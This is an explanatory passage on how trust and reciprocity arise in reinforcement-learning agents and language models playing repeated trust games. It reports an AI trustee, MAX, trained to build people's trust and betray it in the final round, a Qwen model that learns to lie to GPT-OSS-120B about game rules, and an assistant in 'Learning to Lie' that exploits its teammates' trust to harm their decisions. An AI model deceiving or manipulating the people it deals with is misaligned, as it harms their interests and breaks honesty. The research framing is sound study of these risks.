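The amount sent did not affect how often the agents trusted. Pairs that could send only a tenth of the endowment trusted as often as pairs that could send all of it, as expected from the derivation. But the researchers fixed the amount, *x*, in each run, and the agents learned only whether to send it. A pair that always trusts therefore has a trust level equal to *x*, so its level is only 0.1 if the researchers set *x* to 0.1.

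### Neural networks in place of tables

A table works only when there are few situations, and the ten-round trust game has too many possible histories for one. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the history as input and outputs a value for each action, so what it learns from one history carries over to similar ones.

In *Building Socially Intelligent AI Systems*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained deep Q-networks as trustors and trustees. The agents played one another repeatedly, with no human data and no assumptions about how people behave. Under certain conditions, their choices came to resemble those of people in published trust-game experiments.

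*Building socially intelligent AI*, published by UNSW BusinessThink at the business school of one of the researchers, quotes the paper on these conditions. The agents learned "as fixed partners", meaning that the same trustor and trustee stayed together. Their level of cooperation depended on how long their memory was and how much weight they gave to future rewards, and neither relationship was linear. The article adds that the training protocol mattered, and that agents were more likely to trust when they trained on varied scenarios.

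These conditions fit the derivation well. If partners change every round, or if the trustor can't remember a betrayal, the trustee can cheat without losing later income. If the trustee gives future rewards too little weight, it cheats even though it will lose that income. The results also suggest that the reversal in *Decoding trust* wasn't limited to small tables.

Wu and colleagues call the resemblance to people qualitative, so a developer who wants agents to send 50% because people do can't rely on self-play to match that amount. They also present their method as a way to avoid the biases in human data. Self-play does avoid copying, for example, the lower trust that Dvorak and colleagues' participants placed in ChatGPT. But Wu and colleagues still had to choose a memory length and a discount factor, and those choices changed how much the agents trusted.

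### Whether people trust for the same reason

Some of the researchers claim more than a resemblance between the agents' trust and human trust. Yan Wu argues in *Can Artificial Intelligence Agents Develop Trust With Humans?* (2024), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that the conditions under which AI develops trust are "similar to those enabling human beings to develop trust". Zheng and colleagues offer their simulation as a natural explanation of human trust, and compare the shift from distrust to trust with psychological changes in people.

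The best evidence for a shared cause comes from experiments that changed the horizon. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jim Engle-Warnick and Robert Slonim on repeated trust games between people. Experienced players trusted much less when the number of rounds was definite than when it was indefinite. Payoff learners should do the same, since a known last round removes the reason to return money. A similar response to a change in the game is better evidence of a shared cause than a similar average.

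But people also trust others when they expect no future dealings with them. Nearly all the trustors in the 1995 experiment sent money in a game they would play only once, while payoff learners trained on that game should end up sending nothing. Future gains also can't explain the gifts that Cox's participants made.

The time scale differs as well. People send about half of their endowment in the first game, while Zheng and colleagues' agents went through a collapse of trust and needed around a million rounds to settle. People may have done their learning before they reached the laboratory, through years of dealings with family, friends and shopkeepers. To support that explanation, a simulation would have to show agents carrying trust from long relationships into single games with strangers, and the agents in *Decoding trust* don't do this. When the researchers placed 50 of them in a row,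 each playing with its two neighbours, about 70% of the behaviour settled on sending and returning, but an agent's trust in one neighbour did not imply trust in the other.

The match with human behaviour also depends on settings the researchers could choose, since only low learning rates and high discount factors produce humanlike trust. Unless someone measures people's own learning rates and discount factors and finds them in that range, the match shows only that reinforcement learning *can* produce such behaviour, which is a much weaker claim than that people learn to trust this way. Zheng and colleagues accept in their 2026 review that other models of learning and limited rationality may reproduce the same patterns, and that direct experimental tests of the reinforcement-learning account are still lacking.

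The two causes probably overlap. Expected future gains seem to explain part of the trust people show in long relationships, and they explain nearly all of the trust in these simulations, but they don't explain what people do in a single game. A clone of human players, a chatbot and a self-play agent can all send half of their money, but they would do so through entirely different processes.

### The horizon and the memory

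If payoffs don't determine the trust level, other parts of the training set-up must. Designers often choose these parts for convenience, without thinking of them as decisions about trust.

Removing the round number from a trustee's input can reverse its incentive to betray, even though the game and its payoffs stay the same. If an agent trains on games of exactly ten rounds, with $10 for the trustor in each, and sees the round number as trustee, trust can unravel during training from round ten backwards, as it does for selfish players who know which round is last. Without the round number, the trustee has to use one rule throughout. If the trustor stops for good after a betrayal, returning half of $30 every round earns the trustee $150, while keeping everything earns it $30 once.

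Memory can bring the problem back, because an agent that remembers the whole game, unlike one that remembers only the last round, can count the rounds. But an agent with no memory can't punish betrayal. These opposing effects might be one reason why cooperation among Wu and colleagues' agents did not depend on memory length in a simple way. A longer memory also gives an agent many more situations to learn about, and Zheng and colleagues warn in their 2026 review that real decision-makers can have more information than they are able to use.

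Memory also affects agents that have had no training in the game. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the average rewards of language models in a repeated trust game when the prompt showed them between 0 and 80 previous rounds. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B earned 4.15 with no history, 9.91 with two rounds and only 4.38 with 80. Llama-3.3-70B earned 4.00 with no history and 10 with 80 rounds, but when it wrote out its reasoning first, its reward with 80 rounds fell to 5.70. Rewards are not trust levels, and these models did not learn from payoffs, so the cause of the decline may be quite different. Still, the results show that giving an agent a longer record may change how well it cooperates.

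### Who meets whom

Fixed partners are the easiest case for trust. Suppose instead that in each round the trustee meets one of *N* trustors at random, and each trustor remembers only its own dealings. Cheating one trustor then costs the trustee only that trustor's money, and their next meeting is *N* rounds away on average. The same reasoning as before gives a lower limit on the share that the trustee will return:

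*w* ≤ *d* / (*N*(1 − *d*) + *d*).

With one trustor, the limit equals the discount factor *d*. If *d* is 0.9, the limit falls from 0.9 with one trustor to 0.64 with five and 0.31 with 20. A limit of 0.31 is below the break-even return of one third, so trust in the tripling game can no longer last.

The formula also covers a trustor that always meets the same trustee but checks only one return in *N*, chosen at random. Han and colleagues study agents like this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in Perret and colleagues' model, the agents check less often once a partner has proved reliable. If checking reduces their payoff enough, they do better than agents that always check. According to the formula, though, the less often a trustor checks, the smaller the share it can get a trustee to return.

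Reputation can make up for rare meetings, because a trustee that cheats one partner then loses the trust of others. Much of the work since *Decoding trust* has studied reputation. The 2026 review by Zheng and colleagues describes one study that combined Q-learning with reputation on a grid of players, and another that put learners with reputations into networks where players interact in groups. In the second study, reputation substantially increased both trust and collective wealth.

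However, a reputation system helps only if it updates quickly enough. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 trustors and 120 trustees with fixed roles. In each round, every trustor met a random trustee and either sent one unit or kept it. Trustors held a separate trust score for each trustee, starting at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but could see only whether it was low, middling or high. Each interaction moved the score by 5% of the remaining distance to 0 or 1. A trustee therefore had to betray the same trustor eight times to drop from middling to low, and a given pair met only about once in 120 rounds. Trustees also received a small reward for improving their general reputation.

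In some of these simulations, trust kept declining although the payoffs stayed the same. When Guo and colleagues extended the runs from 12,000 to 36,000 rounds at three combinations of settings, trust continued to fall at two and recovered late at the third. The slow trust scores may partly explain the decline, though the study did not isolate their effect. A developer who stopped training early would release a more trusting agent than one who trained it longer, except perhaps in the third case, where the result would depend on whether the recovery had begun.

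Guo and colleagues also gave their trustors different attitudes to losses. At a multiplier of four, a trustor that sent its unit gained 1 if the trustee was trustworthy and lost 1 if not. Some trustors counted losses double, some in full and some at half. Judged one round at a time, sending is worthwhile for the first group if at least two thirds of trustees are trustworthy, for the second if at least half are, and for the third if at least one third are. As the researchers raised the multiplier, the trustors that counted losses at half led the rise in trust. Two agents with the same partners and the same payoffs in money can therefore differ in trust because of one number in the reward function.

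### Exploration and built-in trust

In the argument for distrust, fading exploration removed the last accidental transfers, but in *Decoding trust* fading exploration helped trust to grow. The more often Zheng and colleagues' agents acted at random, the less they trusted, because they couldn't tell a partner's random decision to keep from a deliberate betrayal.

This does less damage when the trustor is forgiving. Suppose the trustee would always return money but acts at random in 1% of rounds, choosing equally between returning and keeping. It then keeps everything by accident once in 200 rounds on average. A trustor that stops for good after one betrayal would stop after about 200 rounds, or about 40 if the trustee acted at random in 5% of rounds. A trustor that pauses for only one round loses far less. Training with a lot of exploration therefore favours forgiving trustors, but forgiveness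 also lowers the share that a selfish trustee has reason to return. An exploration rate that a designer chose to speed up learning can thus affect both the level of trust and the policy behind it.

Some designers build the disposition into the agent openly. As in ordinary self-play, the agents in *In Trust We Survive* (2026) receive only individual rewards, with no bonus for cooperating, but each one also has a trust state, a compact summary of how supportive or hostile its recent interactions have been. High trust makes an agent's behaviour more moderate and coordinated, and low trust makes it more defensive. The method performed well against both cooperative and exploitative opponents in two of the test games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The designer has decided in advance that good treatment should make the agent more cooperative, whereas the agents in *Decoding trust* had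 to learn this from their losses.

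## Reciprocity that lasts only while it pays

The trustees in *Decoding trust* learned to return money because trustors stopped sending it to trustees who kept it. This is *opportunistic reciprocity*, returning favours only while doing so raises the agent's own later payoff. A trustee with a *standing disposition* to reciprocate would return a fair share even when the trustor could do nothing for it afterwards. In a long game, the two kinds of trustee can make identical moves until the last round.

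### When the two behave differently

Suppose the trustor in the ten-round game sends all 20 units each round until a trustee returns less than half of the resulting 60, and then sends nothing in the rounds that remain.

If an opportunist that knows her rule keeps all 60 in round nine, it receives nothing in round ten. If it returns 30, it keeps 30 in round nine and can keep all 60 in round ten, for a total of 90. Returning half is also the better choice in every earlier round, so the opportunist returns half nine times and then keeps everything. A plain exploiter ignores the future and keeps everything from the start.

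| Trustee | Rounds 1 to 9 | Round 10 | Trustor's total | Trustee's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain exploiter | Keeps 60 once, then receives nothing | Receives nothing | 180 | 60 |
| Opportunist | Returns half | Keeps everything | 270 | 330 |
| Tit-for-tat | Returns half | Returns half | 300 | 300 |
| Standing disposition | Returns half | Returns half | 300 | 300 |

Tit-for-tat means doing whatever the partner did last. In this game, a tit-for-tat trustee returns half of a full transfer and nothing after a small one. Suppose the trustor mistakenly sends only 4 units in round five, so that 12 arrive. A trustee with a standing disposition returns 6, and a tit-for-tat trustee returns nothing. An opportunist might return 9 or all 12 to get the trustor to send 20 again, so it can look like the most generous of the three.

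Nine fair returns don't help the trustor tell an opportunist from a trustee with a standing disposition to reciprocate, because both would have made them. If she thought the two equally likely at the start, she should still think so in round ten. Sending 20 units would then bring back 15 on average, so she should send nothing if she cares only about money.

The two can also differ before the last round. A trustee with a standing disposition returns half in all of the following cases, but the opportunist does not. If the trustor can't see what came back in round six until the game is over, the opportunist keeps everything in that round too and finishes with 360. If she has to send 20 units every round whatever happens, it keeps all 600, as the plain exploiter does. A large enough sum can also lead it to betray her early. If she can send 200 units once, in round five, returning half of the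 resulting 600 would leave the opportunist with 300, plus 180 from the remaining rounds. Keeping everything brings it 600, so it betrays her five rounds early.

### One training method, two rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a general method for training artificial opponents to steer people's choices. In one of their three experiments, the opponent was the trustee in the ten-round trust game. They trained it in four steps:

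1. They recruited 232 people online to play the trustor against a trustee that repaid at random. Players earned a cent for each unit they finished with, and generally sent more after a larger share had come back.
2. They fitted a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one round to the next, to predict each person's next investment. This network is a behaviour clone, and a very small one, with only three memory cells. It predicts which of five bands the investment will fall into, from 0–4 units up to 17–20.
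3. They trained a deep Q-network as the trustee, with the clone as its partner. In each round, the trustee received the clone's memory and predictions, the investment and the round number. It then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled money.
4. They tested the trained trustee on new people. The clone no longer chose anything, but it followed each person's moves, so the trustee always had an estimate of how that person would react.

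The clone was necessary because the trustee needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than people could have played.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee, MAX, on its own earnings. Its reward in each round was three times the investment minus the repayment. The other trustee, FAIR, received no reward until the last round, when it lost one point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings. Both trustees learned from the same clone, with the same algorithm and the same five actions.

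They then tested MAX on 209 people and FAIR on 155. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, while FAIR left a significantly smaller gap between the players than either of the others (*p* < 0.001 for each result). MAX repaid a lot at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone sent only about a fifth of their endowment in an early round, MAX returned up to 75%, much as the opportunist did after the mistaken transfer of 4 units. FAIR repaid more overall, and people sent it more as the game went on.

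MAX's reward contained nothing about trust, honesty or deception. It learned to build trust because people who had received good returns sent more, and it learned to betray that trust because a return in round ten earned it nothing. The same reward would have taught it only to exploit if it had played against a clone that sent the same amount whatever came back.

FAIR's behaviour is less like a standing disposition than its name suggests. If the trustor sends *a* units and the trustee returns *b*, the two earn the same in that round when

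20 − *a* + *b* = 3*a* − *b*, or *b* = 2*a* − 10.

After an investment of 10, this means returning 10 of the 30 units, and after an investment of 5, returning nothing. Below 5, the trustor ends the round ahead even if the trustee keeps everything. Yet early in the game, FAIR also made high repayments on small investments, because it needed larger investments later to even out the totals. Like MAX, it used repayments to influence the trustor, but it aimed for equality. If the trustor had 200 units after nine rounds, FAIR had 140, and she then sent all 20, FAIR would do best to keep all 60, just as MAX would, so keeping everything in the last round does not necessarily make a trustee an opportunist.

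The experiment shows that changing the reward can change how a trustee reciprocates. Its exact numbers are less certain, because the clone was trained only on people who received random repayments. If the random trustee was equally likely to choose each of its five actions, it would have returned at least half for nine rounds in a row in about 1% of games, or two or three of the 232. The training data therefore contained little evidence of how people respond to a long run of good returns, or to its sudden end. Both trustees did slightly worse with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of participants partly explain this. They kept the network small to limit errors in unfamiliar situations.

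### The same trustees against language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, repeated the procedure with language models as trustors. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old models now. Each model played 200 games against a random trustee. They then fitted a network to each model's choices, trained a MAX and a FAIR trustee against that network, and ran 50 games between the model and its trustees.

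GPT-3.5 kept investing despite low repayments, and the MAX trustee playing against it earned 377 units, compared with 273 for the MAX trustee that had played people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they finished with more than their MAX trustees, although these trustees occasionally made high repayments to keep them investing. Gemini-1.5 reacted most strongly to good returns and finished with 224 units, while its trustee finished with 205.

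Gemini and the trustee earned 429 units together. Combined earnings are 200 plus twice the total amount sent, so Gemini must have sent about 115 units, a trust level of 0.57. The trustee received about 344 units and kept 205, so it returned about 40%, which is higher than the average of 37% that people return in Johnson and Mislin's pooled experiments. Gemini finished with about 224 units, compared with the 200 it would have had if it had sent nothing. A trustee trained only to maximise its own earnings can therefore score higher on trustworthiness than the average person and leave its partner with a profit.

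Caution protected GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 from MAX, but it lost them money elsewhere. A random trustee that is equally likely to choose any of its five actions returns half of the tripled money on average, or 1.5 units for every unit sent. The two models rarely invested more than 10 units with this trustee, even after the best repayments. They also reduced their investments when FAIR made moderate repayments, so both sides earned little. Zhang and colleagues found that when people played with FAIR, both sides finished with high earnings.

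GPT-4 had been much less cautious in Xie and colleagues' single-round game, where it sent 69% of its endowment. No fixed trust level would have suited both MAX and FAIR. Gemini did well because it adjusted its investments to what the trustee returned. But a trustor that reacts strongly to good returns also gives an opportunist more reason to return a lot early and stop later.

### How a trained opponent changes people's responses

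The trust-game results show that a trained trustee can influence people, but they don't show which of people's reactions it changes. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, studies this question in two simpler tasks that Dezfouli and colleagues also used. One is a go/no-go task, where people press a key for some signals and hold back for others. In the other, people choose repeatedly between two options, either of which may give a reward. Dezfouli and colleagues' opponent had to assign the same number of rewards to both options, but it still got people to choose its target option 70% of the time. It often assigned rewards to the other option when people were unlikely to choose it, so people usually missed those rewards.

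George and colleagues fitted recurrent networks with four hidden units to people's choices. For each kind of event, such as choosing the first option and getting no reward, they calculated the *fixed point*, which is where the network's preference would settle if that event kept happening. With a trained opponent, the fixed point after an unrewarded choice moved from −0.24 to +1.11. If these values are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the probability rose from 44% to 75%. The fixed points after rewarded choices did not shift significantly (*p* = 0.396).

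The paper has two abstracts that interpret this differently. In one, the opponent selectively changes particular responses, while in the other it reshapes the whole pattern of decision-making. The lack of a clear shift after rewards fits the first interpretation better. Both abstracts report that people's fixed points without the opponent predicted how susceptible they would be (*r* = −0.60). George and colleagues propose monitoring such changes to detect manipulation.

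Neither task involves trust, so the result only suggests what to look for in a trust game. There, the nearest equivalent of an unrewarded choice is a disappointing return. If people became slower to reduce their investments after disappointing returns, an opportunistic trustee would profit. Researchers could test this by comparing how people react to the same low return from MAX and from a random trustee.

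Other researchers have trained an AI directly on a model of people's trust. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant in a trivia game learned how its three human teammates' trust in it changed, and used that knowledge to harm the team's decisions.

### Whether self-interest is trustworthy enough

Some philosophers and social scientists would call MAX trustworthy in the early rounds. The best-known account of trust that supports this view comes from the political scientist Russell Hardin. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002, quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records), Hardin explains that I trust you because you "value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests seriously. He calls this *encapsulated interest*, because your interests include mine.

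In the trust game, a trustor needs the trustee to return enough money, and a trustee who would lose future income by keeping it has a reason to return it. By this argument, the trustor doesn't need to know whether the trustee is also kind or honest. This is useful for designers, who can lengthen a relationship or add a reputation system more easily than they can verify an agent's motives. Gemini's profit also shows that a trustor can gain from dealing with a purely selfish partner.

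For Hardin, a reliable partner is trustworthy only if he acts with the other person's interests in mind. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, recounts Hardin's example of Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on Kant but did not trust him, in Hardin's sense, because he didn't walk with their interests in mind. MAX arguably meets this condition in the early rounds, since it adjusts its repayments to each trustor so that she keeps investing.

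Other philosophers disagree about whether motives matter to the definition of trust. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Annette Baier holds that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, so someone who counts on a partner's selfishness isn't trusting that partner. Katherine Hawley denies that the trustee's motives distinguish trust from reliance. A designer doesn't need to settle what counts as trust, but still needs to know the trustee's motive because it affects what the trustee will do in round ten.

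Faulkner objects to Hardin on this point. The trustee's interests include the trustor's only while the exchange continues, so they give the trustee no reason to return money in a single game or a known last round. Yet people do return money in single games with strangers, which encapsulated interest can't explain. It therefore can't be all there is to human trustworthiness.

Hardin could accept much of this. His account correctly implies that MAX is not trustworthy in round ten. Encapsulated interest therefore seems a sound rule for when to rely on a payoff-trained agent, but it is easy to miss that the trustor is safe only while the trustee would gain less by cheating now than it would lose later. The 200-unit transfer in round five broke that condition well before the end of the game.

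### Reputation with a known last round

Backward induction assumes that the trustor knows the trustee is selfish. If she thinks the trustee might be disposed to reciprocate even when it doesn't benefit him, a selfish trustee has a reason to maintain that impression, even when both players know which round is last.

Suppose, for example, that in the tripling game a new trustor arrives each round, sees all earlier returns, and sends either 20 units or nothing. The trustee returns either half of the tripled amount or nothing. Sending is worthwhile if the chance that the trustee returns half is at least two thirds.

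In round ten only a trustee with a standing disposition returns anything, so the trustor must be at least two thirds sure that she has met one. In round nine an opportunist may still return the money to improve its reputation. Let *p* be the trustor's belief in round nine that the trustee has a standing disposition. In equilibrium, if *p* is below two thirds, opportunists return just often enough that a fair return raises the belief to exactly two thirds. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fair return is *p* divided by the probability of one. That probability is therefore *p* / (2/3), and it reaches two thirds when

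*p* = (2/3)² ≈ 0.44.

Each additional round multiplies the required belief by two thirds. In round one it is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%, so a very small chance of meeting a trustee with a standing disposition is enough for trust to begin.

If 10% of trustees have a standing disposition, opportunists always return half in the first four rounds. In rounds five to nine, if the trustor sends money, opportunists return half with probabilities of about 73%, 62%, 58%, 53% and 40%. In round ten they keep everything. MAX showed a similar overall pattern, although it learned against a model of a single trustor and did no such calculation.

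Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this kind of theory with people. In each of eight periods, a lender chose whether to lend and a borrower chose whether to repay. The experimenters usually gave a borrower payoffs that favoured keeping the money, but with a small probability gave payoffs that favoured repaying. After many repetitions of the eight-period game, play was roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers repaid more often and until later in the game than it predicts.

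Camerer and Weigelt show that this would be rational if lenders came to the laboratory believing there was an additional 17% chance that a borrower would prefer to repay. In the tripling game above, a belief of 17% is enough to start trust when at least five rounds remain. But Camerer and Weigelt inferred the 17% from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it is weak evidence that lenders held this belief. A later experiment gave similar results with the original payoffs, but changing the borrowers' payoffs shifted behaviour in a direction the theory does not predict.

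Reputation partly answers the last-round problem for Hardin's side, since selfish borrowers can have good reason to repay for most of the game. But this works only if lenders believe that some borrowers would repay even without such a reason. If everyone knew that every borrower was like MAX and that round ten was the last, trust would unravel again.

Faulkner discusses a related problem in the philosopher David Gauthier's argument that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who keeps fair bargains with others disposed to do the same, because people avoid partners they know to be exploitative. This gives exploitative people a reason to appear trustworthy. Faulkner compares them to the viceroy butterfly, an edible species that looks like the unpalatable monarch. As mimics become more common, their appearance becomes a less reliable signal. The number of mimics depends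 on the population's circumstances, so one can't assume that most partners who look trustworthy are trustworthy.

A developer can test for this kind of mimicry by changing only what the trustee is told about future rounds. The developer shows it the same record of past play twice, saying once that ten more rounds will follow and once that this round is the last. If it returns 30 units in the first case and 5 in the second, 25 of the 30 depend on what it expects to gain later. Because the record is the same in both cases, the test doesn't mistake a trustee like FAIR, which is evening out the totals, for an opportunist. But the test can miss an opportunist that expects the results to decide whether people trust it later, since it has a reason to return all 30 units both times.

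## Payoff training on top of human imitation

Developers often train a policy to copy people, using recorded games or human writing, and then train it further on a reward. Imitation gives the agent a sensible starting point, so it doesn't have to discover by accident that sending money can be profitable. But the reward training can overwrite the level of trust that the agent copied. Researchers have studied how much of that trust survives, though mostly in games that resemble the trust game.

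### Cooperative models that learn to be greedy

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) put several small open language models through this second stage. The models were from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played both sides of a two-player game, and each side was rewarded for its own points.

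The training method is a multi-player version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning for language models. It has four steps:

1. A program sets up a game, including all its chance events, and the model plays that same game several times.
2. For each turn, the program adds up the points that the player earned from then on, counting later points slightly less.
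3. It subtracts the average total from the other plays of the same game. The difference is the *advantage* of that turn.
4. Training makes the words the player wrote in that turn more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model plays a game four times and earns 40, 30, 20 and 30 points from a given turn onwards. The last three plays average 26.7 points, so the first play has an advantage of 40 − 26.7, or about 13. The calculation doesn't use the partner's points.

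One of the three games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B and left out the game's name so that the models couldn't just recall how to play. In another game, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls without talking.

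Trust-and-Split is the closest of the three to a trust game. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, the other at 1. Each player sends the other one message, then asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to them. Both players then see the hands and the requests, so they can punish a lie or a greedy request in the next round.

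The pair does best when both are honest and the player who values the coins more takes all ten. Since each player is equally likely to have the winning hand, each averages 50 points a round this way. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

Greed gains very little against a cooperative partner in this game. When the learner has the losing hand and asks for ten coins instead of none, it gains five coins, worth 5 points in total, and the partner loses 50 points. A learner rewarded only for its own points will still learn to ask for ten, unless the partner punishes it later.

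All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started above the greedy payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy payoff for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. Starting out cooperative therefore didn't prevent the collapse into greedy play that self-play can produce in agents with no human data.

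In Trust-and-Split, the trained models still told each other their hands honestly before asking for all ten coins. A lie gains nothing against a partner who asks for all ten whatever the message. Piche and colleagues then trained a Qwen model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which responded to messages but did not learn during the experiment. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. In some rounds, Qwen claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and asked for fewer coins. The same false claim worked on GPT-5 nano, though in only one training run. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano both date from 2025 and were set to reason only briefly, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

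### Training that rewards reciprocity

A simple remedy is to reward each player with the total points of both. Agents that Piche and colleagues trained this way averaged 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. But they kept cooperating even with greedy agents, and earned 17.5 points in those games while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

*Advantage Alignment* is meant to teach both. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed it for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It is an *opponent shaping* method, in which an agent takes into account that its partner is also learning. Agents trained with LOLA, an earlier method of this kind, learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it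 infeasible for language models.

Advantage Alignment changes only the number that decides whether an action becomes more or less likely. In ordinary payoff training, that number is the agent's own advantage in round *t*, written *A*₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment uses

*A*₁(*t*) + β γ × *A*₂(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) *A*₁(*k*),

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. *A*₂(*t*) is the partner's advantage in the current round, which is positive if the round went better than usual for the partner. The sum measures how well the agent itself has done so far. The factor γ is a discount below 1, so recent rounds count most, and β sets the weight of the whole addition.

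Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and an agent makes a generous move in round three with an advantage of −2 for itself and +5 for its partner. If the agent's advantages in the first two rounds were +4 and +2, their discounted sum is 0.81 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.04. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 × 5.04, or about 11.3, which brings the total to about 9.3, so training makes the generous move more likely after similar histories. If the agent's earlier advantages were −4 and −2, the total would be about −13.3, and training would discourage the same move. Ordinary payoff training would discourage it in both cases because it uses only the agent's own advantage of −2.

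The agent therefore learns to help a partner after good rounds and to stop after bad ones. Duque and colleagues derived this pattern without setting out to make agents fair. They assumed that a partner tends to choose actions that have high value for the partner, so an agent that benefits from some of those actions should make them worth repeating.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment in eight separate runs per game and tested each run over 256 games. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

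| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the total of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost only slightly to greedy agents. They took some advantage of the unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with each other and, after losing the first round, defected against a partner who always defected.

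The 41.6 is an average of two quite different outcomes. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 each, the other six must have averaged about 46. A developer who trains one agent this way might not get a cooperative one, and would have to test it before releasing it.

When Piche and colleagues set β to zero, every run became greedy. Training without a store of earlier versions to play against also ended in greedy play in Split No-Comm, but not in the other games. All three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model.

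They also trained an ordinary payoff learner against fixed, already trained Advantage Alignment agents. It learned to cooperate because those agents punished greed, so this is another case of opportunistic reciprocity.

The training requires the partner's advantage, which the program can calculate only from the partner's rewards. These are easy to get when both players are copies of one model, but a company whose agent bargains with another company's agent wouldn't normally have them. Once trained, the agent doesn't need the partner's rewards.

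The designer also has to choose the weight β. If it is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, the added term dominates, and Piche and colleagues found that agents could then increase that term by doing badly themselves. The term is a product, so it is positive when both factors are negative, and a move that harms the partner after a run of bad rounds is rewarded. They used the smallest β that reliably avoided greed, which was 0.5, 1 or 2 depending on the game. For more than two players, the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sums the term over all the partners.

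### A penalty for leaving human play

Reciprocity learned in this way needn't resemble human trust. A developer who wants to keep the human level of trust can add a penalty, called the *human anchor*, for moving away from that level.

Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a clone of human players sends the amount *a*, and let *u*(*a*) be the average payoff from sending it. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to maximise

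Σ π(*a*) *u*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/τ(*a*)].

The first sum is the agent's average payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the clone, which grows as the agent's play departs from the clone's. The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each unit of divergence.

The best policy has a simple form. Define π\*(*a*) as τ(*a*) × exp(*u*(*a*)/λ), divided by a constant *Z* that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals

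λ log *Z* − λ Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/π\*(*a*)].

The agent can't change the first term. The second sum is another divergence, so it is smallest when π equals π\*. The agent should therefore choose each amount with probability proportional to the human probability times exp(payoff/λ).

Suppose people send 0, 5 or 10 of their 10 units with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which gives an average of 5.5. Trustees return 1.11 units for each unit sent, so the trustor ends with 10, 10.55 or 11.1 units. Only differences in payoff matter, so one can subtract 10 from each. At λ = 1, the three weights are

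- 0.2 × exp(0) = 0.20 for sending nothing,
- 0.5 × exp(0.55) = 0.87 for sending 5,
- 0.3 × exp(1.1) = 0.90 for sending 10.

Dividing by their total, 1.97, gives probabilities of about 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, so the agent sends 6.8 units on average. The table shows the results for other values of λ and for trustees who return only 0.96 units for each unit sent.

| λ | Average sent when 1.11 comes back | Average sent when 0.96 comes back |
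|---|---|---|
| Very large (the clone) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The two columns correspond to trustees who return 37% and 32% of the tripled money. This small drop takes an unanchored payoff learner from sending everything to sending nothing, but at λ = 1 it changes the average by less than 2 units. The designer can use λ to set the level of trust anywhere between the clone's and the payoff learner's, and to set how strongly the agent reacts to a change in returns.

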